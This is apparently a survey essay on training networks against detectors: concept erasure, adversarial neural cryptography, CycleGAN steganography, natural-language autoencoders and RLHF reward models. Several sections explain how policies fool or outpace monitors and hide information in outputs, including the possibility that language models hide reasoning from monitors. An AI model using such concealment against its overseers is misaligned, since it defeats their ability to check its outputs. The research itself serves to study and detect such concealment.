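*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. The mixed network defended better against the original cyclic attacker than a purely convolutional one did. This is encouraging, but resistance to a fixed attacker is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. KataGo's own patches cut the success of known attacks to almost nothing, and new attackers still won.

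KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those are improvements in ordinary play, where KataGo was already superhuman when the first cyclic attack succeeded.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to train attackers, so that a defender can face many more of them, and training methods that help the defender generalise from a few. They also suggest replacing the single opponent in self-play with a population of different strategies, which might expose weaknesses like the cyclic one before an attacker does.

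## Removing an attribute from a representation

Neural networks often encode more about their inputs than their task requires. A network trained only to judge the mood of a tweet may also encode the author's race or age in its representation of the text. Engineers may want to remove such an attribute, especially if the network will help decide who gets a loan or a job. A common method is to train the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, against a classifier trained to predict the attribute from it. The encoder is then the policy, and the classifier, usually called the adversary, is the detector. Experiments on this setup test quite directly whether training against such a detector removes information or only conceals it.

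### Gradient reversal

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in 2015, originally to help networks cope with data from a new source. The network has an encoder h, a classifier c for the main task and an adversary a. For an input x with task label y and attribute z,

- the adversary minimises L(a(h(x)), z)
- the encoder and the task classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(a(h(x)), z),

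where L is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets how hard the encoder works against the adversary.

A special layer between the encoder and the adversary implements this. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but during training it multiplies the gradients flowing back by −λ. The adversary gets an ordinary gradient and the encoder gets a reversed one, so a single pass trains both. This updates the two simultaneously, though some implementations alternate between them.

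### Testing the encoder with a fresh classifier

Elazar and Goldberg tested gradient reversal on tweets. Their race labels came from a corpus that infers race from the writer's location and choice of words, so the labels correlate strongly with language. They used 166,000 tweets with these labels for training and 10,000 for evaluation. For age and gender, they used about as many tweets from 436 people whose details annotators had looked up by hand.

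The main tasks had no inherent link to these attributes. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and mentions from the text. They also balanced the data so that random guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, and its final state of 300 numbers was the representation. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

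In the table, the adversary's result is how far its accuracy is from 50%, because a classifier that is right 49% of the time would be right 51% of the time if we flipped its answers.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary encoder | Adversary's distance from chance | Fresh classifier, adversarially trained encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
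| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

So adversarial training did remove some information, or at least kept this kind of classifier from recovering it. The fresh classifier's advantage over chance fell by 59% for race in the emoji task, but by only 16% for gender. Someone who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that almost nothing was left in any of the four cases.

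These figures may understate the problem, because the fresh classifier used the same tweets that the encoder had trained on. On 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy in the emoji and race setting rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the encoder had only failed to generalise, and found that it had not fully removed the attribute from its training data either. Fresh classifiers trained on 90% of the training tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%.

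They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The next table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy for the best variant of each kind.

| Adversary | Emojis, race | Mentions, gender | Mentions, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger, 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Higher weight, λ from 1.5 to 5 | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

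No method worked best everywhere, and none brought the fresh classifier down to chance. Giving the adversary more capacity sometimes made removal worse. When the adversary had 5,000 hidden units, the fresh classifier predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly better than with no adversary. Stronger adversarial pressure also destabilised training. At λ = 5, the emoji classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

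Resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs, which puts a new detector into the loop, did no better than the other methods. Giving the adversary a head start before the encoder began to respond did no better either.

Some of the remaining signal came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders and ten fresh classifiers, then compared the tweets that at least nine classifiers got right with the tweets that only half of them got right. The first group contained much rarer words. A rare word gets few updates during training, so the encoder may never learn to disguise it.

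### How the adversary can stay at chance

The encoder's objective may explain part of the gap. A fixed adversary's loss is highest when it is confidently wrong, so the encoder's best response is to swap the two groups' representations. A newly trained classifier could still read the attribute perfectly after the swap. Once the adversary has adapted, the encoder swaps the groups back, as in the two-channel game. Over the whole cycle, the adversary is right about half the time, even though the attribute remains readable throughout.

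With small steps, the adversary can stay at chance the whole time. Suppose the representation has two numbers, and the two groups are centred on the points μ and −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction. The adversary guesses the group from the sign of w·h, where h is the representation and w is its list of weights. To keep the mathematics simple, let the adversary raise w·μ and the encoder lower it:

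dw/dt = μ
dμ/dt = −w.

This is the xy game with vectors in place of numbers. Starting from w = (0, 1) and μ = (1, 0), the solution is

w = (sin t, cos t)
μ = (cos t, −sin t).

The adversary keeps turning w towards μ, but the encoder turns μ away at the same speed, so w·μ stays at zero and the adversary's accuracy is exactly 50%. Because μ always has length 1, a fresh classifier that uses the direction μ is still 84% accurate. With alternating steps of size 0.1, the adversary's accuracy instead stays between about 46% and 54%.

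A faster adversary does not fix this. If it learns five times as fast, its accuracy swings above and below chance, while a fresh classifier scores between 67% and 84% because the encoder has stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg saw their adversary's accuracy fluctuate around 50%, which fits this explanation, but a real encoder has many other ways to evade an adversary.

### Larger networks and other data

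The gap can be much wider than in the tweet experiments. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) used gradient reversal to train BERT, a widely used language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies without encoding their gender. By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy at predicting gender was close to chance. New classifiers then predicted it correctly more than 99% of the time, about as often as they could from the original BERT, so the training had removed essentially none of the information about gender.

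Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in biology in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue type, sequencing platform and source dataset from an adversary. Each training step updated the adversary five times, then the encoder twice, then made one update for age prediction. The extra adversary updates were meant to expose any remaining information about the hidden attributes.

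A newly trained logistic regression (a linear probe) still recovered considerable information about the attributes, even though the adversary's loss had risen and levelled off as if they had been removed. The probe's accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight increased, though not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes correlate with age. Limited capacity seems an unlikely explanation, because their adversary had several layers and a linear probe outperformed it. Correlation is more plausible, since an encoder that must preserve age can't discard everything related to it.

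### Removing one direction at a time

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and edits its finished representations. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and others proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the attribute, and call its weights θ.
2. Delete the component of every representation that lies along θ.

This procedure also alternates, training the detector to convergence each time. It cannot cycle, because a deleted direction never comes back. A representation with 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions to remove, so the process must end, at the latest when it has removed them all.

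INLP often deletes much more than it needs to. Take a representation with two numbers, z + n and n, where the attribute z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and n is unrelated noise with variance 1. The noise stands for everything we want to keep. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which gives z exactly. INLP deletes that difference and leaves z/2 + n in both positions. A new classifier can still predict z from this with 69% accuracy, so the next round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes n too. Deleting just the first number would have removed z and kept n.

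Ravfogel and colleagues therefore look for the best deletion directly, with a method called R-LACE. They define a game

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(θ·Px, z),

in which the detector chooses θ and the eraser chooses a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions. The possible projections do not form a convex set, so R-LACE also allows mixtures of them. It then alternates a gradient step on θ with a gradient step on P, and after each round it moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix.

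Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex-concave. However, the logistic loss is convex in both θ and P, and the eraser maximises it over P, so the usual convergence guarantees do not strictly apply. The method still worked well in their experiments. On the biographies, always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Treatment of BERT's representations | New probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
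|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Alternation succeeded here on the same kind of data where gradient reversal had failed, probably because R-LACE's eraser can only delete directions, whereas an encoder trained with gradient reversal can rewrite the whole representation and move the attribute elsewhere. R-LACE also leaves only one direction to find, so a linear detector is unlikely to lag far behind the eraser.

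### Why zero covariance stops a linear probe

Alternating optimization is unnecessary when the probes are linear. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribute linearly guarded if no linear probe can predict it with a lower average loss than a probe that ignores the representation, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every group has the same average representation.

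Let z be 1 for a share π of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the two groups. The covariance between representation and label is

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z]
= πμ₁ − π(πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀)
= π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

It is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. Now take any linear probe, with score w·x + b. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average score, so within each group

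E[L(w·x + b, z) | z] ≥ L(w·μ_z + b, z).

If both groups have the same average μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every input the score w·μ + b. So for every linear probe, there is a constant probe that does at least as well.

The converse is also true. Start with the best constant probe under the logistic loss, which assigns probability π to every input. The gradient with respect to its weights is

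E[(π − z)x] = −Cov(x, z).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, so a linear probe can learn something.

LEACE makes the covariance zero while changing the representations as little as possible on average. For an attribute with two values, let s be the covariance vector, Σ the covariance matrix of the representations and m their mean. The edited representation is then

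r(x) = x − s·[sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

In the two-number example, s = (1, 0), and the fraction equals the first number minus the second, which is z. LEACE therefore subtracts z from the first number, which leaves both numbers equal to n.

| Method | What is left of (z + n, n) | Best probe's accuracy on z | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (z/2 + n, z/2 + n) | 69% | 0.5 |
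| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| R-LACE | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

R-LACE changes the representation more than LEACE does because it deletes the whole first number, including the noise. LEACE uses the second number to work out how much of the first is noise, and keeps that noise.

LEACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender to chance on BERT's representations of the biographies, and it ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

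However, reducing leakage does not always reduce bias. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in the profession classifier's success rate. LEACE cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations. Linear guardedness makes the average scores of men and women equal but doesn't equalise error rates within each profession.

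### An attribute that linear probes miss

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attribute is 1 when the numbers differ and 0 when they match (their exclusive-or).

| Representation | Attribute |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 |

Both groups have the average (0, 0), so the covariance between the coordinates and the group label is zero. Logistic regression can do no better than assign a probability of ½ to every point. But |x₁ − x₂| is 2 for one group and 0 for the other, and a network with two hidden units can compute it, so a nonlinear probe can classify every point correctly.

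If we apply LEACE to this representation, it changes nothing, because there is no covariance to remove. A linear probe would report that the attribute is absent both before and after. (The guarantee concerns average loss rather than accuracy. A linear rule set by hand, such as guessing 1 unless x₁ + x₂ is above 1, gets three of the four points right, but training with a convex loss gives no reason to choose it.)

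Real representations also contain hidden structure of this kind. After using R-LACE to erase gender from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear classifiers predicted gender at close to chance, but two nonlinear classifiers were still over 90% accurate. They advise passing linearly erased representations only to linear classifiers.

Most of a language model is nonlinear, so later layers may turn information hidden from a linear probe back into a form that the probe can read. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at each layer in turn, fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. When they erased part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model had relied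 heavily on part-of-speech information.

These edits were made to a model after training. If a model were trained with LEACE in place, it might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. This would be the same kind of concealment that gradient reversal produces, even though the linear detector was perfect at every step. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether this would happen.

### Protection against nonlinear probes

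Blocking every nonlinear probe is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that doing so without damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. A partner with the key could use it, but no practical probe could read it, so a fresh-detector test would miss it.

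One practical approach replaces the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to nonlinear functions. It adds up the squared strengths of all the relationships between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. In the exclusive-or example, ordinary covariance is zero, but the function x₁x₂ varies with the label, so HSIC is positive. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are fully independent. For n samples, the estimate is

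HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²,

where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of every pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts the averages. Since this is a formula, there is no adversary that can fall behind the encoder.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC to erase attributes gradually. Each round trains a small encoder to reduce its output's dependence on the attribute while preserving dependence on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. A second step then rearranges that output so that the useful information is easier to preserve in the next round.

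Akbari and colleagues tested each method with several kinds of nonlinear probe and scored it by the most successful one. Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to near chance on all three datasets. The best earlier method for each dataset left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on versions of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on the original BERT.

The loss of accuracy on the main task depended on the data and on the language model. When Obliviator had the task labels, it could erase race from tweets with little loss. The loss was larger on the biographies, but it became mild when Obliviator had the profession labels and the representations came from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and predicting profession partly reflects how a particular model mixes the two, and may not be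 inherent in the data.

### How much a perfect eraser can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out the smallest possible loss. Let X be the original representation, A the attribute and Z the erased representation, computed from X alone. Perfect erasure means that Z shares no information with A, or I(Z; A) = 0. The information that Z keeps about X is then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A),

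where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. If X always reveals A, as the paper assumes, this limit equals H(X) − H(A). Erasing an attribute with two equally common values therefore need not cost more than one bit.

Four equally likely representations, x₁ to x₄, contain two bits of information. If x₁ and x₂ belong to one group and x₃ and x₄ to the other, one of those bits identifies the group. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to one output, and x₂ and x₄ to another, removes that bit and keeps the other.

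A deterministic eraser can reach the limit on retained information if and only if the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Otherwise, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses an eraser that maps each input to a randomly chosen output. In a simulation with unequal groups, this eraser fully removed the attribute but kept less information than the limit allows. The theory assumes a finite set of possible representations with known probabilities, but for a real language model those probabilities can only be estimated.

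Losing one bit can greatly reduce accuracy if the task depends on that bit. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group have a positive label. If group membership is perfectly erased from a representation, predictions made from it must be positive at the same rate q in both groups. They are wrong for at least |0.8 − q| of the first group and |q − 0.2| of the second, which averages at least 30%. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, even if the original representation gave the label exactly.

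*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes closer to keeping everything except the attribute. An encoder turns x into an erased representation, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from that representation and the attribute. Because the decoder gets the attribute separately, the erased representation doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on HSIC between the erased representation and the attribute.

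They prove that the erased representation keeps exactly H(X | A), the same limit as above, if it is independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect. The proof assumes that the representation combines the attribute with other information that is independent of it, which is not true in the 80% and 20% example. The proof also does not show that training will find this ideal solution.

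The next table compares the method with Obliviator on the biographies, at roughly equal levels of remaining gender information. Simai and colleagues ran their own method without profession labels, while the ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without those labels.

| Source of the representations | Probe's accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
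|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Much of the damage that Obliviator did to BERT's representations was therefore avoidable. On Llama, gender was only partly erased, since a probe still predicts it well above chance. On BERT, the nonlinear probes do little better than always guessing the more common gender. This is much stronger evidence of removal than an adversary's score during training, but it covers only the kinds of probe that Simai and colleagues tried.

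## Networks that learn to hide a message from a third network

The encoders trained on tweets did not need the attribute they were hiding, so destroying it would have scored just as well. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, studied a game in which one network has to read a message that another must not. Destroying the message would therefore fail, and alternation succeeds only if the networks learn to conceal it.

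### Three networks and a shared key

The networks are called Alice, Bob and Eve, the traditional names in cryptography. Alice and Bob together are the policy, and Eve, the eavesdropper, is the detector. Alice receives a message P of 16 random bits and a random 16-bit key K, and produces a ciphertext C of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. Bob tries to reconstruct P from C and K, while Eve tries to reconstruct it from C alone.

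Let d be the number of bits by which a reconstruction differs from the message, counting partial errors as fractions. The three objectives are:

- Eve minimises its own average error, L_E = E[d(P, P_Eve)].
- Bob should minimise L_B = E[d(P, P_Bob)].
- Alice and Bob jointly minimise L_B − L_E, where L_E is the error of the best possible Eve against the current Alice.

The joint objective makes Alice and Bob a Stackelberg leader, since it assumes that Eve will play a best response to whatever code they choose. Finding that best response at every step would take far too long, so Abadi and Andersen approximated it by alternating between training Alice and Bob on one minibatch of up to 4,096 examples and training Eve on two. This gave Eve a slight advantage without fitting Eve too closely to the current code.

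### Why Eve should guess at random

Taken literally, the joint objective rewards Alice and Bob for making Eve wrong about every bit. But an Eve that is always wrong can become always right by flipping its answers, so the next update would undo all their progress. Abadi and Andersen therefore replaced the term −L_E with a penalty for any departure from random guessing. If Eve gets e of the 16 bits wrong, the penalty is

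(8 − e)²/8².

The penalty is 0 when Eve gets half of the 16 bits wrong, and 1 when Eve gets none or all of them wrong. Flipping all of Eve's answers changes the number of wrong bits from e to 16 − e, which leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty is also very small when Eve is close to chance. If Eve gets 7 bits wrong, it is only 1/64, so after training Eve usually does slightly better than chance. Abadi and Andersen tried penalties that grow linearly with Eve's advantage but did not get satisfactory results.

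Networks trained to hide which of two datasets an image came from can oscillate when training changes the representations of both datasets. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the same flipping in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. They describe an alternative that trains the encoder until the detector gives each dataset a probability of one half.

The rotating-vector example, in which an encoder kept its adversary at chance without removing anything, shows what this change can do. There the encoder lowered w·μ, where w is the adversary's list of weights and ±μ are the centres of the two groups. Suppose it lowers (w·μ)²/2 instead, which is smallest when the adversary guesses at random. The motion becomes

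dw/dt = μ
dμ/dt = −(w·μ)w,

so the squared length of μ changes at the rate −2(w·μ)². The signal can now only shrink. From the same starting point, w = (0, 1) and μ = (1, 0), the accuracies are roughly:

| Time | Adversary in training | Fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% |
| 10 | 51% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 59% |

The rotation is gone and the encoder removes the attribute, but very slowly, because an adversary close to chance gives it almost nothing to correct. The adversary's score returns to near 50% long before the information is gone. The encoder in this example also has no reward for keeping the signal, whereas Alice and Bob have to keep the message.

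### What fresh Eves recovered

In a successful run, Bob and Eve started with high error rates. Alice and Bob then began to communicate, but Eve was gradually learning to read their code too. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob changed the code in ways that Eve could not follow, and Eve's error rate rose again. By about step 15,000, Bob was making almost no errors and Eve's accuracy was close to chance.

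Training failed in 6 of 20 runs, meaning that either Bob's error never fell below 0.05 bits or Eve's never rose above 7.3. For each of the other 14, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained a new Eve from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. Across these runs, the best of the five Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. On average, the best Eve recovered about 10 of the 16 bits, where guessing would give 8.

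Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and the best fresh Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Half of the 20 runs met it. With minibatches of 512 examples instead of 4,096, only a third did.

Abadi and Andersen also tried a public-key version, in which Alice and Eve both see a public key and only Bob has the matching secret key. In most runs Alice and Bob seemed to be communicating secretly, but a newly trained Eve could then read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, the messages withstood five newly trained Eves. When that Alice and Bob were trained further, Eve learned to decrypt their messages, so the earlier secrecy had probably depended only on the encoding being obscure.

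### Hiding one value and publishing another

Abadi and Andersen also tested whether the networks could learn which information to hide. They generated sets of four correlated numbers, A, B, C and D. Alice received A, B and C, and published an estimate of D along with a ciphertext. Bob used both, plus the key, to make a better estimate of D. Eve saw what Alice sent and tried to work out C. Hiding C from Eve is difficult because C and D are correlated, so a perfect public estimate of D would reveal something about C.

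Alice and Bob minimised the squared errors of the two estimates of D plus the absolute covariance between Eve's guess and the true C. The absolute value serves the same purpose as the random-guess penalty. Without it, Alice and Bob could lower their loss by making Eve's guess reliably wrong, which gives a large negative covariance.

A network can predict C fairly well from how common each value is, without any information from Alice. Abadi and Andersen therefore trained a "Blind Eve", which was given the distribution of C but none of Alice's output. Early in training, the real Eve's error was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than Blind Eve's. The difference later fell to zero, while the public estimate of D remained only slightly worse than Bob's. The real Eve had trained alongside Alice and Bob, so this result is weaker evidence that C was hidden than the same result from a newly trained Eve would be.

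### When Eve's task is too narrow

Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, repeated the game with a network simple enough that they could read the code it had learned. The network was able to learn the one-time pad, which combines each message bit with its own random key bit by exclusive-or (written ⊕) and is unbreakable if nobody reuses the key. It usually learned something weaker. One code included

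c₁ = p₃ ⊕ k₀
c₃ = p₁ ⊕ k₀,

where p, k and c are bits of the message, key and ciphertext. The two lines share a key bit, so c₁ ⊕ c₃ = p₁ ⊕ p₃, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell whether the two message bits are equal.

Eve can't use this to improve its score, because when the message is random, the fact that two bits are equal doesn't help predict either of them. Eve still gets half of them wrong on average, and a fresh Eve with the same task would do no better, however long it trained. The fresh-detector test can therefore miss a leak if the new detector has the same narrow task as the old one.

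Coutinho and colleagues gave Eve an easier task. Eve chooses two messages, Alice encrypts one, and Eve has to identify which one. Against the code above, Eve can always succeed by choosing one message with p₁ = p₃ and one with p₁ ≠ p₃. They also trained Eve on 60 minibatches for every 3 that Alice and Bob received. The table shows how many runs produced a one-time pad.

| Message and key length | No Eve | Eve reconstructs the message | Eve chooses two messages |
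|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 8 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 bits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In this experiment, a stronger detector produced much better concealment. That was the goal, but it would be a problem for someone training a detector to uncover hidden information.

### Photographs hidden in maps

Alice and Bob had an explicit instruction to hide something. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a network that hid information without one. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without needing matched pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. As in other GANs, discriminators judge whether the results look real. A further term in the objective,

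‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph x or map y after a round trip. Its purpose is to make the map show the same place as the photograph.

An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph, because it leaves out details like the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet Chu and colleagues found that the reconstructed photographs were almost identical to the originals. In one case, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey.

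F had stored the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

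Chu and colleagues could make G produce any photograph they wanted by adding a small, carefully chosen signal to an unrelated map. The signal they needed became smaller as training went on, because G was learning to decode such signals.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found hidden signals in two other translation systems trained with a reconstruction term. They suggest that the discriminator fails to detect the signal because it is never given a real and a generated image of the same content. To measure how much information was hidden, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour found in real maps, which wipes out faint signals, and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. This detects hidden information without a classifier trained to read it.

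They tried adding noise to the map before it reaches G, so that a faint signal no longer helps with reconstruction. They also tried adding a second discriminator, which receives the original photograph and its reconstruction side by side and is trained to tell which is which. On aerial photographs, wiping the signal raised the reconstruction error by 21.8 for the standard CycleGAN, 12.3 with added noise and 7.5 with the second discriminator. The last figure is harder to interpret because those runs also gave reconstruction less weight. Both remedies made translation slightly more accurate, but neither eliminated the hidden signal. In a test on video-game street scenes, the version with the second discriminator still hid road markings.

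### When concealment pays

In both experiments, training also rewards keeping the information. Alice could keep Eve at chance by sending noise, but then Bob would get half the bits wrong too. CycleGAN could satisfy its discriminators with clean maps, but it would lose the reward for reconstruction. Removing the information and concealing it perfectly would otherwise score equally well, but a reward for keeping it makes perfect concealment score better. Retraining the detector will not change this as long as there is a channel that the receiver can read and the detector cannot.

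Concealment also requires the receiver to have an advantage over the detector. Bob has a key that Eve lacks. G trains together with F, whereas the discriminator must recognise the signal without seeing the source photograph. A reward for keeping information does not by itself produce encryption. In all 30 of Coutinho and colleagues' runs without Eve, Alice and Bob communicated perfectly, but none of their codes was secure. One code shuffled the message bits and ignored the key.

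Information can also survive when nothing rewards keeping it, as it did in the tweet experiments, because the detector lags behind the encoder or the encoder stops getting useful gradients. In that case, a better detector or longer training may help remove it. But if the main task needs the information, even a perfectly trained policy will keep it. Many real cases are probably between these two, like the network that had to predict the age of mice while hiding attributes that may correlate with age.

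### Language models and reconstruction through text

Neither experiment shows that current language models hide information, or that they would learn to if trained against a monitor. In both, the sender and receiver trained together, and gradients flowed from the receiver's errors directly into the sender. Their messages were lists of numbers or pixels, which have plenty of room for faint signals, whereas language models write in words. Alice also only had to encode a given message, not reason in code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed a production model hiding its reasoning in innocuous text, and that this is much harder for models to learn than hiding a given message.

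*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a closer analogue to CycleGAN. One language model describes another model's internal activations in words, and a third model reconstructs the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the first model could earn more reward by hiding a code in its text.

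Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, much as Chu and colleagues had added noise to maps. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow over training, so they found little evidence of a hidden code. However, they had taught the describer to write ordinary summaries before training it for reconstruction. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. They think enough optimization would probably lead to hidden codes.

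Readable text can also be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) repeated the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, but started the describer on deliberately false summaries. After training, a separate AI judge rated 99.3% of the descriptions' claims about the text as implausible, but the descriptions still let the third model explain 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% when the describer started on normal summaries. The false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the third model learns to read, which would be a hidden code. But the false summaries also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and that may be enough to explain the result. In a side experiment that kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the one about the last word, the system still explained 67% of the variation.

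## Reward models retrained as the policy changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. The language model is the policy, and the reward model is the detector. In the simplest version, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model in rounds, or update it at every step.

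### Reward models and the KL penalty

One round of RLHF has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train the reward model R on these choices. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, people prefer answer y₀ to answer y₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^(R(y₁) − R(y₀))), so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

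In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model's. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, so this is called the KL penalty. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give a short proof that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

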